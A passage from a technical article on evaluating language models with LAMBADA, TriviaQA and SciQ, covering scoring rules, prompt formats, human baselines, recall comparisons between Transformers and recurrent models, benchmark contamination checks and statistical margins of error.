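The reader did well when it had to choose a name or follow turns in a conversation, and poorly when it needed outside knowledge, such as the fact that explosions make noise. The person did almost equally well on most kinds of passage. With at most 24 passages per row, each of the middling percentages could easily be off by 10 points, but the difference between the first two rows and the last is too large to be due to chance. A score of around 50% can thus come mostly from shallow cues, but much higher scores can't, since a model that gets 86% right must have inferred at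 least some of the words that its passages never mention.

### Scoring a word made of several tokens

The usual rule counts an answer as correct only if every token of the last word is the model's first choice, so a model can fail even when it gives the correct word the highest probability. Suppose the correct word after "I've always loved" is "dancing", and the model gives the token "re" a probability of 0.36 and "danc" 0.30. If "re" leads equally often to "reading" and "relaxing", each of these words has a probability of 0.18. If "danc" is followed by "ing" with a probability of 0.9, "dancing" has a probability of 0.30 × 0.9 = 0.27. "Dancing" is therefore the most probable word, but the software marks the model wrong because "re" was the most probable first token.

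The rule can also be too generous, because it checks only the tokens of the correct answer, not what the model would write next. If the answer were "dance" and the model was about to write "dancers" as "dance" plus "rs", the model would still get credit.

At least one older program checks only the final token of the passage. If the answer is "dancing", split into "danc" and "ing", the model receives "danc" in the prompt and only has to add "ing", which is much easier. Testers using unfamiliar code can check for this by printing a few items whose answers have several tokens.

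Perplexity should be calculated per word. If a model gives the whole word a probability of 0.27, its perplexity is 1 ÷ 0.27, or about 3.7. If the word is split into two tokens, averaging over them would give the square root of this, about 1.9, although the model is no better. Averaging per token would also give an advantage to models that split words into more pieces.

LAMBADA has 5,153 test items, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 0.7 points. *Pythia* (2023), the report on the Pythia model family, reports the same margin for its LAMBADA results. The choices described below can change the score by ten points or more.

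### Text, filter and prompt

Two versions of the test passages are in wide use. The original release is in lower case and has spaces around punctuation and inside contractions, so the sentence about dancing begins "aside from writing , i 've always loved". OpenAI's version looks like ordinary printed text, with capital letters. The ordinary formatting helps a model trained on such text, and the capitals make it easier to spot names, which are nearly half of the answers.

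Scores on the two versions are therefore not comparable. Radford and colleagues undid similar preprocessing in their language-modeling tests, which improved GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points. The Language Model Evaluation Harness's *LAMBADA* page lists the versions as separate tasks, `lambada_openai` and `lambada_standard`. If a score in a report is labeled only "LAMBADA", readers can't tell which version was used.

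A second choice is whether to stop the model from predicting words that could not end a sentence. Radford and colleagues found that most of GPT-2's mistakes were reasonable continuations but not reasonable last words. After "I've always loved", for instance, a model might predict "the", as in "the sound of a violin", because nothing in the prompt indicates that only one word is left. The researchers therefore added a stop-word filter, which excludes common function words and takes the most probable remaining word. It raised GPT-2's accuracy from 52.66% to 63.24%. The filter should rarely block a correct answer, because so few of the answers are function words.

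They did not limit GPT-2 to words from the passage, which had helped earlier systems so much. By their count, 19% of the answers don't appear there, and the restriction made GPT-2's score worse. (Paperno's and Chu's teams give 16% and 17%. The exact share depends on whether "signs" counts as a repeat of "sign".)

For GPT-3, OpenAI left out the filter and changed the prompt. The few-shot prompt starts with short example passages, each ending in a blank, followed by an arrow and the missing word. In one, Alice is friends with Bob and goes to visit her friend, and the answer is "Bob". The test passage comes next, also with a blank at the end. The model can infer from the examples that the answer must be exactly one word, and the period after the blank shows that this word ends the sentence.

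GPT-3 scored 86.4% with this prompt and 76.2% when it just continued the passage. The prompt also lowered its perplexity from 3.00 to 1.92. But the same prompt lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20%, and with only one example it lowered accuracy at every model size. A weak model apparently needs several examples to recognize the pattern, and the smallest ones don't recognize it even then.

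Scores elsewhere can also be lower with more examples. *Pythia* reports five-shot accuracy of 43.3% for its 410-million-parameter model and 49.3% for its one-billion-parameter model. *Mamba* (2023), which tested the same family with no examples, lists 51.4% and 56.1%. The two sets of results may come from different stages of training, so the examples may not explain the whole gap. The number of examples also differs between tools. DeepEval's *LAMBADA* page gives five as both the default and the maximum, while most comparisons of base models use none.

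Differences in the text, the filter or the prompt can confuse people who try to reproduce a published score. In *GPT2 Reproduce results with lm-evaluation-harness*, the Hugging Face user david5819 ran the smallest GPT-2 on `lambada_openai` and got 32.6% instead of the 45.99% that OpenAI had reported. The harness applies no stop-word filter, which probably explains most of the gap, but perhaps not all of it, since the perplexity was also higher (40.1 instead of 35.1). Both scores are valid, but 32.6% is the one to compare with other zero-shot scores from the harness.

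### How well people do

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the blog post that introduced GPT-2, puts human accuracy on LAMBADA at "95%+" and human perplexity at about 1 to 2, but gives no source for either figure. Passages entered the test only after two people had correctly guessed the last word. This selection makes a very high accuracy plausible, but it doesn't measure how well a new reader would do.

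The person who labeled 100 LAMBADA passages for Chu and colleagues also guessed the final words, and got 86 right. That included 79 of the 87 passages where the answer appeared earlier in the text, and seven of the 13 where it didn't. Some passages probably got through LAMBADA's filter because two people happened to think of the same word, and a third person thought of another.

The 86% figure is still the better one to use, but it comes from one native English speaker and has a standard error of about 3.5 points. It also fits poorly with OpenAI's perplexity range of 1 to 2. A reader might give every first guess a probability of 86%, be right 86% of the time, and spread the remaining 14% evenly over 1,000 other words, which include the right one whenever the first guess is wrong. That reader's perplexity would be about 4, well above OpenAI's range.

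GPT-3's 86.4% is about the same as the human reader's score, but the test favored people over language models because the researchers removed passages that people found hard and passages that simple models found easy. On 100 passages from the unfiltered control set, the same reader guessed only 36 of the last words. Predicting the last word of an ordinary passage is thus hard for people too, and a human score on LAMBADA is a very poor measure of how well people predict text in general.

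The control set would be a useful companion to the main test. *Universal Transformers* describes the set's purpose as making sure that a low LAMBADA score isn't simply due to a model being bad at predicting text. The set can also expose the opposite problem, as it did with the neural readers. The harness's page lists no task for it, so a tester would have to add one.

### What 75 tokens can show

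LAMBADA is known as a test of long-range dependencies, or links between words that are far apart, and Radford and colleagues describe it this way. That description was reasonable in 2016, when many language models made little use of text beyond the current sentence. But GPT-2 could already take in 1,024 tokens, more than 13 times the length of an average LAMBADA passage, and current tests of long inputs go past 100,000 tokens.

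The test still shows whether a model can carry information from one sentence to the next. To measure this directly, a tester can run each item again with only the last sentence in the prompt. Up to ten people, with three guesses each, failed to name the missing word from that sentence alone, so a human score would be close to zero. A large language model might do better, because it has read many similar sentences and can estimate word probabilities more accurately than a person making three guesses. The difference between the two runs, in accuracy or in the log-probability of the answer, is a fairer measure of the use of context than the score with the whole passage.

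Even a large difference doesn't show how well a model uses context in longer texts, because most passages would fit in a context window of only 100 tokens.

### Comparing LAMBADA with tests of recall

The question matters most for designs that save memory. Most language models are Transformers, which store an entry for every earlier token and use attention to look up the relevant ones each time they predict a token. The store grows with the text, so long inputs take a lot of memory and computation. Mamba and other recurrent models instead keep a fixed-size summary, called the state, and update it after each token. In *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024) found that a Mamba model with 1.3 billion parameters generated text about 26 times as fast as a Transformer of the same size.

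A state of fixed size can hold only a limited amount of information. To measure this limit, Arora and colleagues gave models lists of pairs such as A 4, B 3, C 6, and then asked for the number paired with each letter. Attention solved the task perfectly. The researchers also proved that, to solve the task in general, any recurrent model needs a state that grows at least in proportion to input length. Within each design, models with larger states nearly always had better recall.

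This weakness doesn't show on LAMBADA. *Mamba* reports that its models beat Pythia, a family of Transformers trained on the same data, at every size and on every test in the paper, including LAMBADA. Arora and colleagues trained a Transformer and a Mamba model on the same ten billion tokens and ran both on a group of short tests, then on three tests in which the model has to find information in a text.

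| Test | Transformer | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Average of short tests, including LAMBADA | 47.6 | 46.8 |
| SWDE (extracting facts from web pages) | 42.0 | 25.9 |
| FDA (extracting facts from documents) | 73.2 | 12.9 |
| SQuAD (answering questions about a passage) | 36.2 | 28.2 |

The two models differ by less than a point on average across the short tests, but by 60 points on FDA. The researchers say the short tests need little recall because their texts are so short. The models could still differ more on LAMBADA itself, since the first figure is an average.

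*Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) lists LAMBADA separately. It compares several designs with 1.3 billion parameters, all trained the same way on 100 billion tokens. The recall column shows the average of six tests with inputs of up to 2,000 tokens. In the needle test, the model has to find one planted fact in about 8,000 tokens of other text. The hybrid in the last row combines Mamba-2 with attention to the most recent 2,000 tokens.

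| Model | LAMBADA accuracy | LAMBADA perplexity | Recall average | Needle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 48.3% | 13.7 | 38.1% | 0.0% |
| Mamba-2 | 45.2% | 12.4 | 26.8% | 55.8% |
| Mamba-3 (MIMO version) | 47.8% | 11.7 | 28.4% | 35.6% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 49.6% | 11.9 | 28.1% | 97.6% |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 48.1% | 11.4 | 29.9% | 97.8% |
| Mamba-2 hybrid | 48.1% | 11.3 | 39.7% | 25.4% |

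Gated DeltaNet beats the Transformer on LAMBADA but trails it by ten points on recall. The Transformer also has the worst LAMBADA perplexity in the table and one of the better accuracies, so even the two LAMBADA measures disagree about it. (TriviaQA is one of the six recall tests, and there the Transformer and Mamba-2 are practically level.)

Adding attention gives a cleaner comparison, because the rest of the design stays the same. *Gated DeltaNet-2* does this for six recurrent designs. The recall average rose by 11 to 14 points in all six. LAMBADA accuracy rose in five and fell in one, with changes between −0.9 and +4.1 points. LAMBADA is therefore somewhat sensitive to better recall, but a researcher who watched only that score could easily have missed a large improvement.

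The needle results point to a second limit. The hybrid found 51.8% of the needles in 4,000 tokens and 25.4% in 8,000. A window of 2,000 tokens covers 50% and 25% of those texts, so the model probably found a needle only when it lay inside the window. A LAMBADA passage takes up less than 4% of that window.

Recalling something from far back in a text and recalling many things at once are separate problems, and the designs differ in which one they handle better. The Transformer found no needles in 8,000 tokens, probably because its training texts were only 4,000 tokens long. *DeciMamba* (2024) found the same pattern in small models trained on 2,000 tokens. A Pythia model could no longer retrieve a hidden passkey from 4,000 tokens, while a Mamba model of similar size still succeeded at 8,000, though it had to remember only the passkey.

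Recurrent models can fail even on short inputs when there is more to remember. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) used artificial sequences of only 32 tokens. The Transformer recalled all ten pairs, the largest number tested, with at least 99% accuracy. Two versions of Mamba reached that accuracy with one pair but not with two. Full-sized language models can remember more than this, but the experiment shows that the number of facts can matter more than the distance. LAMBADA is undemanding in both respects, since a typical passage is short and has only a few characters and objects to keep track of.

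Results on realistic long inputs are less clear. *LongMamba* (2025) reports that Falcon-Mamba-7B, a model without attention, scored 1.3 to 6.7 points below three Transformers of similar size on a set of long-context tasks. The models had different training data, so the difference in design may not explain the gap.

Researchers who work on such designs now tend to measure recall with tests other than LAMBADA. *Gated Slot Attention-2* (October 2026) reports LAMBADA alongside tests of language modeling and commonsense reasoning, and measures recall with needle tests at several lengths. A sharp drop on LAMBADA would still be a useful warning, because a model that fails to retrieve a name within 75 tokens is unlikely to retrieve it after 8,000.

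## Checking whether the test was in the training data

A language model may complete a LAMBADA passage correctly because it inferred the last word from the context or because it trained on the novel, and the score is the same either way. Contamination means that test questions, answers or source passages were in a model's training data. It is a risk for all three tests because their items have been public for about ten years. How far it distorts a score depends on what the training data included.

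### Facts, source passages and leaked answers

One TriviaQA question asks which river Norwich is on. A model may have learned the answer, the Wensum, from an article about the city. A closed-book test measures recall of such facts, so learning the answer this way isn't contamination. If the model trained on the document that the tester supplies in an open-book test, only the open-book score becomes unreliable.

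The model may also have seen the question together with its answer. This is likely for many TriviaQA questions, because Joshi and colleagues took them from public quiz websites, and copies of the dataset have since appeared online. Such a model does know which river Norwich is on, but its score no longer shows how it would do on other trivia, because it will do better on the questions it has seen than on a new quiz of the same difficulty.

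SciQ questions are less likely to have been in the training data. The passages come from textbooks, some of which are free online, but training on those teaches a model the subject rather than the test questions. Crowd workers wrote the questions for the dataset, so no website had them before 2017. A model can have seen a SciQ question with its answer only if its training data included a copy of the dataset or something derived from one.

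Each LAMBADA test item is a passage taken verbatim from a novel, so training a model on that novel also trains it on the missing word in context. LAMBADA's own training set leaves out the novels used for the test, but a full copy of the Book Corpus includes them.

### Repeated questions within TriviaQA

Quiz writers often ask about the same facts, so a trivia test can overlap with its own training set. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel measured this overlap for TriviaQA in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (2020). They compared 78,785 training questions with the 11,313 questions in the unfiltered development set, which researchers often use as a test set.

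For 71.7% of TriviaQA's test questions, an accepted answer was also an accepted answer to some training question. This overlap is less surprising given that popular answers such as David Bowie come up repeatedly and TriviaQA lists almost 14 accepted forms per answer.

To find repeated questions, three annotators worked through a random sample of 1,000 test questions. For each one, they saw up to 50 training questions with similar answers and looked for a paraphrase with the same answer. They found one for 33.6% of the sample. For example, the test question "What is measured by a Hygrometer?" matches the training question "what does a hygrometer measure?" In a check of 100 matched pairs, 81 differed by only a word or two. When two people checked the same 100 items for repeats, they agreed on 93% of them.

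Lewis and colleagues then split the scores of several systems by type of overlap. FiD, DPR and RAG search Wikipedia before answering. BART is a closed-book model trained on TriviaQA's questions and answers. The last two rows give scores for programs that find the most similar training question and copy its answer.

| System | All questions | Repeated question | Repeated answer only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
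| FiD | 67.6% | 87.5% | 66.9% | 42.8% |
| DPR | 57.9% | 80.4% | 59.6% | 31.6% |
| RAG | 56.8% | 82.7% | 54.7% | 29.2% |
| BART | 26.7% | 67.3% | 16.3% | 0.8% |
| Copying, matched by meaning | 28.9% | 81.5% | 11.2% | 0.0% |
| Copying, matched by shared words | 23.5% | 68.8% | 5.1% | 0.0% |

BART scored lower than a program that can only copy answers from the training data. Of the test questions, 33.6% repeated training questions, and BART scored 67.3% on those. They contributed about 23 points to its overall score, which is most of the total. FiD got about 29 of its 68 points from repeated questions.

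Not all of the drop from left to right is due to memorization. Common answers, such as countries and famous people, are more likely to appear in the training set, so the questions in the last column tend to have rarer answers and would probably be harder for any system.

These results matter much less for a base model that never trained on TriviaQA's training set. A few-shot prompt gives it only a handful of the training questions, so it can't have learned a third of the test from them. The results matter again if a developer fine-tunes the model on the training questions. Ordinary web text can also contain the same quiz questions in different words, so removing every exact copy of the test questions may still leave paraphrases of a third of them.

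### Searching the training data for matching words

The most common check looks for sequences of words that appear in both a test item and the training data. In the analysis for GPT-3, Brown and colleagues ignored capitals and punctuation and flagged an item if it shared any such sequence with a training document. They chose a sequence length of 8 to 13 words for each test, using 10 for TriviaQA and 13 for LAMBADA.

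OpenAI had meant to remove these overlaps before training GPT-3. Its software cut out any matching sequence of 13 words, along with 200 characters on either side, unless the sequence appeared in more than ten documents and was therefore probably a stock phrase. But a bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books, the source of LAMBADA's passages. Retraining GPT-3 would have cost too much, so OpenAI measured the overlap instead.

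A match doesn't prove that the answer was in the training data. In three reading tests, the search flagged more than 90% of the items, but in every case the researchers inspected, the training data contained the source passage but not the question and answer. The search also covered text that wasn't used to train GPT-3, because training used only 40% of the filtered web documents.

The opposite error, missing a match, is harder to notice. The two hygrometer questions share no sequence longer than two words, so this method can't match them. It can also miss exact copies of short questions. "What is the least dangerous radioactive decay?" has only seven words, so it can't contain a matching sequence of eight. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) makes both points and concludes that the right sequence length depends on how long a test's items are.

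Developers have used different rules to decide whether a test item is contaminated. For PaLM, Google counted an item as contaminated if more than 70% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the training data. For Llama 2, Meta allowed up to four mismatched tokens within a match. For GPT-4, OpenAI searched the training data for three random 50-character strings from each item. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, compared several rules on 13 benchmarks, including TriviaQA, with seven Llama 1 and Pythia models. They found that rules requiring matches longer than eight tokens, or more than one occurrence in the training data, missed contamination that seemed to affect scores. They preferred to count only the longest match in each item, so that stock phrases from unrelated documents don't together make a clean item look contaminated.

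Even a well-chosen filter finds few paraphrases. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for programming problems equivalent to those in two tests. They used one model to find candidates by meaning and another to judge them. They then ran several developers' filters on the confirmed pairs. The best filter caught 6.5% for one test and 0.3% for the other. Their definition of a duplicate is broad, though, because a training example counts if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test problem, even if the two look nothing alike.

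That definition would be useless for closed-book trivia. An encyclopedia sentence stating that Norwich is on the Wensum would count as a duplicate because it is enough to answer the question, but the test measures learning from such sentences. For TriviaQA, it makes more sense to look for quiz questions, including reworded ones, than for every text that states the fact.

### Comparing flagged and clean items

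Once a search has flagged some items, the tester can compare the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on the rest. The usual estimate of how much contamination raised the score is

estimated inflation = accuracy on all items − accuracy on clean items

Brown and colleagues published the necessary numbers for GPT-3 on TriviaQA and LAMBADA, but did not evaluate it on SciQ. The TriviaQA results cover the development questions with Wikipedia documents, and the last row shows LAMBADA without the fill-in-the-blank format.

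| Test | Items flagged | All items | Flagged items | Clean items | Estimated inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 1,390 of 7,993 (17%) | 71.2% | 70.8% | 71.3% | −0.1 points |
| LAMBADA | 2,209 of 5,153 (43%) | 86.4% | 86.9% | 86.0% | 0.4 points |
| LAMBADA, no blanks | 2,209 of 5,153 (43%) | 77.8% | 78.5% | 77.2% | 0.6 points |

On LAMBADA, GPT-3 scored 0.9 points higher on the flagged passages than on the rest. The standard error of this difference is about one point, so chance could explain it. Even if the true difference were two standard errors larger, or 2.8 points, it would raise the overall score by only 1.2 points, because 43% of the passages are flagged (0.43 × 2.8). The same calculation for TriviaQA gives at most 0.4 points. Contamination that this search can detect therefore added little to either score.

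The LAMBADA result is more remarkable because the researchers judged much of the overlap to be genuine. They note that the fill-in-the-blank format rules out the simplest use of memory, which is to continue the novel's text. The format without blanks allows this, and its gap between flagged and clean passages was slightly larger (1.3 points), but still close to the margin of error. Measuring perplexity might have revealed more, because training on a passage can make its last word more probable without changing whether the model gets it right.

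Comparing scores on flagged and clean items works only if the two sets are equally difficult. On DROP, one of the three reading tests with heavy overlap, GPT-3 scored 37.0 on the flagged items and 29.5 on the clean ones. Only 6% of the items were clean, and the researchers think those were a different kind of question. Testing a much smaller model, which has much less capacity to memorize, is a control that takes little compute. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, removing the flagged items lowered GPT-3's accuracy by three points. A model 25 times smaller showed a similar drop, which suggests that the flagged items were easier to begin with.

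The clean group may also be contaminated. Suppose that having seen an item raises a model's accuracy on it by 10 points, that the search flags 17% of the items, and that the model has seen 80% of the flagged items and 30% of the "clean" ones. The true inflation is

10 × (0.17 × 0.8 + 0.83 × 0.3) ≈ 3.9 points

but the comparison finds only 0.9, because it treats the raised score on the clean items as the honest one. This is a real concern for TriviaQA, where so many questions have paraphrases in circulation. GPT-3's result shows that exact copies did little, and it leaves open how much the paraphrases helped.

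### Checking a model whose training data are secret

Outsiders usually can't search a commercial model's training data, so they have to look for signs of memorization in its behavior. A model tends to give higher probabilities to text it has trained on, so one approach is to measure the average probability of a test item's tokens, or of only the least probable ones, which are harder to predict without having seen the text.

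In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested four methods of detecting whether a model has seen a text, using models they had trained themselves. They chose at random which texts to insert in the training data and how often, so they knew what each model had seen. They report the chance that a method ranks a text the model has seen above one it hasn't, so guessing would score 0.5. On questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the methods scored 0.52 to 0.58 when a model with eight billion parameters had seen the question once. The best method scored 0.73 with four copies, 0.94 with 16 and nearly 1 with 64. Because the methods do little better than guessing when a question appears only once, a negative result is weak evidence that a test was not in the training data.

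On TriviaQA, a tester should apply this method to the wording of the question, not to the answer. A model trained on other text about Norwich will give "Wensum" a high probability even if it never saw the question, but that training wouldn't make the exact wording of a quiz question probable. On LAMBADA, the tester should apply the method to the earlier sentences of the passage. Both tests require comparable text that the model can't have seen. Comparing older texts with newer ones works poorly, because they also differ in ways unrelated to whether the model was trained on them.

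Another method checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a dataset's items in their published order than to the same items shuffled. This can reveal that the model trained on the dataset file, but it would miss questions learned from quiz websites, where the order is different.

Testers can also rewrite the items. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models on text that included up to thousands of copies of MATH, a set of competition problems. The models memorized the text without learning any mathematics. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell to about zero, the same as for models that had never seen the test.

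Wording made little difference to recall in Calderon and colleagues' tests, so a large drop in score on reworded TriviaQA questions would be a reason to suspect that the model saw the originals in training. For the many LAMBADA passages whose answer is a name, a tester can change the names throughout the passage. If Gabriel becomes Martin and the model still answers "Gabriel", it is probably recalling the novel from training.

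A model that passes a check for exact copies of the test may still have been trained on paraphrases of it. Wei and colleagues trained one model on several paraphrases of invented biographies instead of exact copies, and it could still answer questions about the people in them. A model that has seen several versions of a quiz question may likewise recognize a new one. The only way to rule this out is to write new questions about facts that are in no model's training data, as was done for RepLiQA, but such questions don't measure trivia knowledge.

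### Adding test questions on purpose

Researchers can avoid the problem of unequal difficulty by choosing test items at random and adding them to the training data. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues mixed questions from seven benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, into ordinary web text. They inserted some questions four times and others up to 144 times, and left 10,000 out. They also removed near-duplicates, because all seven benchmarks contain questions that reveal the answers to others.

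The table shows accuracy for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. This ratio is called Chinchilla-optimal, after the model Chinchilla, because Chinchilla's developers found that this ratio makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation.

| Parameters | Never seen | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
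| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Four copies of the questions in the training text raised the accuracy of the two larger models by about 16 points, though a single copy of 10,000 questions makes up only 0.003% of the training tokens for the 774-million-parameter model.

The gain shrinks when a model trains on more text. For the smallest model, 12 copies added 18 points at twice the Chinchilla ratio but had no measurable effect at 15 times the ratio. In another run, Bordt and colleagues inserted the questions only early in training. After the model trained on five more Chinchilla-sized portions of new text, even the questions with 144 copies gave no advantage. They saw the same effect in OLMo-7B, a larger open model. Four copies of four tests raised its accuracy by 17 points on average, but 87% of the gain disappeared during the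 next 13% of the remaining training.

Part of the explanation is weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at every training step. If γ is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay, the direct contribution of an old update after T steps is multiplied by

(1 − γλ)ᵀ

With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, for example, only 5% is left after 100,000 steps. Actual forgetting was faster than this formula predicts, since training on new text also overwrites what was learned from old text. The text has to be new, though, because when the researchers repeated the same 100 million tokens, the advantage stopped shrinking before it reached zero. Memorization was strongest when the copies of a question were spread evenly through training, which is probably how popular quiz questions appear in web text.

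Later experiments confirm the main pattern. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) planted test questions in the training data of a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, trained at seven times the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters. Including four copies of a question raised the score by about one point, and including 144 copies raised it by about 19.

The study by Wei and colleagues is the closest parallel to TriviaQA because it includes PopQA, whose questions a model has to answer from memory in its own words. They inserted questions up to 256 times into the training data of models with one and eight billion parameters. In models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on PopQA. In models trained on 500 billion tokens, memorization grew more slowly with the number of copies. Texts inserted only in the first quarter of training had no remaining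 effect on the final model, while those inserted in the last quarter had an especially strong effect.

Training a model on some PopQA questions improved its accuracy on the others only slightly. This makes sense for trivia, since learning which river Norwich is on doesn't help answer a question about hygrometers. Any inflation of a TriviaQA score should therefore come mostly from questions that were in the training data.

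The length of the answer also affects how much contamination raises a score. In the experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues, putting up to ten copies of MATH in the training data barely helped models that had to write out a full solution, and accuracy jumped only at around 100 copies. One wrong token can stop a model from reproducing the rest of a long memorized text, and the gains were smaller for longer solutions. TriviaQA answers are only a few tokens long, so their length offers much less protection against memorization. The largest model in the study had 344 million parameters, and larger ones may need fewer copies.

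Contamination during fine-tuning is more dangerous because the model trains on little or no new text afterwards. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a seven-billion-parameter model averaged 53.3% after fine-tuning on a mixture that included three copies of six benchmarks, compared with 42.5% after fine-tuning on a similar amount of clean data.

Even reworded test items can raise scores when they appear in fine-tuning data. Spiesberger and colleagues replaced 500 of 10,000 fine-tuning examples with rewritten items from one half of MuSR, a reasoning test. After ten passes, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the *other* half than models fine-tuned on clean data. The researchers call this amount realistic, but they based that estimate on a test of basic programming tasks and found no natural duplicates of MuSR. In one of the three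 models, the gap appeared late and partly because the clean version got worse. The result probably applies more to reasoning tests, whose items share a method of solution, than to tests of separate trivia facts.

### What developers disclose

GPT-3's analysis is still unusually informative because it gives the rule for flagging items, the number flagged, and the scores on both flagged and clean items. Brown and colleagues also withheld results on five language-modeling tests that were almost entirely in the training data. *GLaM* (2021), a report on a Google model, used a very similar search and flagged 1,125 of LAMBADA's 5,153 passages (22%) and 2,121 of 11,313 TriviaQA questions (19%). It doesn't give separate scores for the flagged and clean items, so readers can't tell whether the overlap raised the model's scores. Neither report covers SciQ.

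Later reports disagree about the size of the effect. According to Bordt and colleagues, OpenAI concluded in its GPT-4 report that "contamination overall has very little effect on the reported results", while Meta estimated that contamination might have raised Llama 3's scores by up to eight points on PIQA and 14 on HellaSwag.

Test items can remain in training data even when a developer has promised to remove them. The Olmo team filtered its training data, but Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in the data for one stage of Olmo 3's training. The team has since corrected the mistake. Outsiders could find it only because the data are public, so the finding doesn't show whether Olmo is more contaminated than models with secret data.

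Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023) argue in *NLP Evaluation in trouble* that researchers should measure contamination separately for every benchmark and flag papers whose conclusions it undermines. For the three tests here, it would also help to disclose whether the training data included quiz websites, the Book Corpus or any of the tests' own training sets.

### How much contamination inflates scores

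Singh and colleagues believe that developers have underestimated the problem. In their comparison, broader matching rules found larger gaps between scores on all items and scores on clean ones than several developers had reported, and larger models often gained more. But they could not independently check which items had helped a model, so they treated a rule as better if it found a larger gap. This favors high estimates, and a gap can also arise because the flagged items are easier. That is especially likely with TriviaQA, because questions that match web text are likely to concern well-documented facts, which models recall better anyway.

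Contamination may matter less because models can forget test questions they were trained on. Researchers have tested this by planting questions in the training data, which lets them measure the questions' causal effect on scores. That effect fades when the model goes on to train on enough new text. Bordt and colleagues infer from weight decay that Llama 3 405B has probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data, but nobody has run the planting experiment on a model of that size. The inference also doesn't cover questions that keep reappearing until the end of training.

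Differences in training conditions explain much of the disagreement. A large model trained on relatively little text memorizes passages that appear only once, while a small model trained on a lot of text can forget passages that appear many times. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter, so by this reasoning it should have been unusually prone to memorizing its training data. But its scores on flagged and clean items were almost the same on both TriviaQA and LAMBADA, perhaps because most of the items appeared only once or twice in its training.

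For a base model trained on ordinary web text, the best guess therefore seems to be that contamination raises scores on these two tests by a few points at most, though paraphrased trivia questions could raise them further. An increase of ten points or more is plausible if the items were in the fine-tuning data or the last part of training. Few developers publish enough detail to show which case applies to their model.

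Contamination is less of a problem for researchers who compare training methods, provided they train all their models on the same data. It then affects every model, so a difference of a few points is less likely to come from it. This is less true when the models differ in size or in the amount of training, because both change how much a model remembers. A larger model may score higher on TriviaQA partly because it remembers more of the leaked questions, and only a search of the shared training data can show how many leaked.

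## Checking whether the score can still rise

A model that scores 96% on SciQ gets 40 of the 1,000 test questions wrong, and a better model can improve only on those 40. Some of them may be faulty, for example because the answer key is wrong, and knowing more science doesn't help with those. If the better model gets only a few more questions right, the difference may be due to chance. A test has a ceiling effect when scores are so close to the highest attainable score that it can no longer separate good models.

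### How much of a score is chance

The questions in a test are a sample of the many that its creators could have used, and another sample of the same kind would give the same model a slightly different score. The usual 95% margin for a score *p* on *n* questions is

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For a SciQ score of 96% on 1,000 questions, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.96 × 0.04 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.2 points, so the interval runs from 94.8% to 97.2%.

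| Test | Score | Questions | Wrong answers | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 96% | 1,000 | 40 | ±1.2 points |
| LAMBADA | 80% | 5,153 | 1,031 | ±1.1 points |
| TriviaQA, Wikipedia subset | 85% | 7,993 | 1,199 | ±0.8 points |
| TriviaQA, sample of 500 | 85% | 500 | 75 | ±3.1 points |

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, which repeated questions are not. It is also inaccurate near 100%, and it gives a perfect score a margin of zero. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, is more accurate there. For a model with no mistakes on 1,000 questions, it runs from 99.6% to 100%.

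The margin accounts only for variation from the choice of questions. Training the same design again from a different random start can also change the score, so a comparison of training methods needs several runs of each.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

If two models each scored about 96% on separate sets of 1,000 questions, the margin for the difference between them would be about 1.7 points. When both answer the same questions, the comparison is usually more precise. Most questions are easy for both models or hard for both, and these add nothing to the difference. If *b* is the number of questions that only the first model gets right and *c* the number that only the second gets right, then

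standard error of the difference = √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

Suppose one model gets 970 of SciQ's 1,000 test questions right and another gets 960. If only one of the two models is right on 20 of the questions, the first must be right on 15 of those and the second on five. The standard error of the difference is then 0.45 points, so the one-point lead is more than twice the standard error. If there are 50 such questions, split 30 to 20, the standard error is 0.71 points and the same lead could easily be due to chance. Treating the two scores as if they came from different questions would give a standard error of 0.82 points in both cases.

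McNemar's test makes the same comparison by calculating how often a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven. The probability is 4% for 15 to 5 and 20% for 30 to 20. If two models disagree on only five questions, even a 5–0 split has a 6% chance of arising by luck, so the test can't separate them at the usual 5% level. Models near 100% often disagree on very few questions, so they are harder to compare even though each score has a small margin of error.

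This calculation needs each model's answer to each question. Someone who has only the two published percentages has to use the wider margin.

### How many TriviaQA questions are ambiguous

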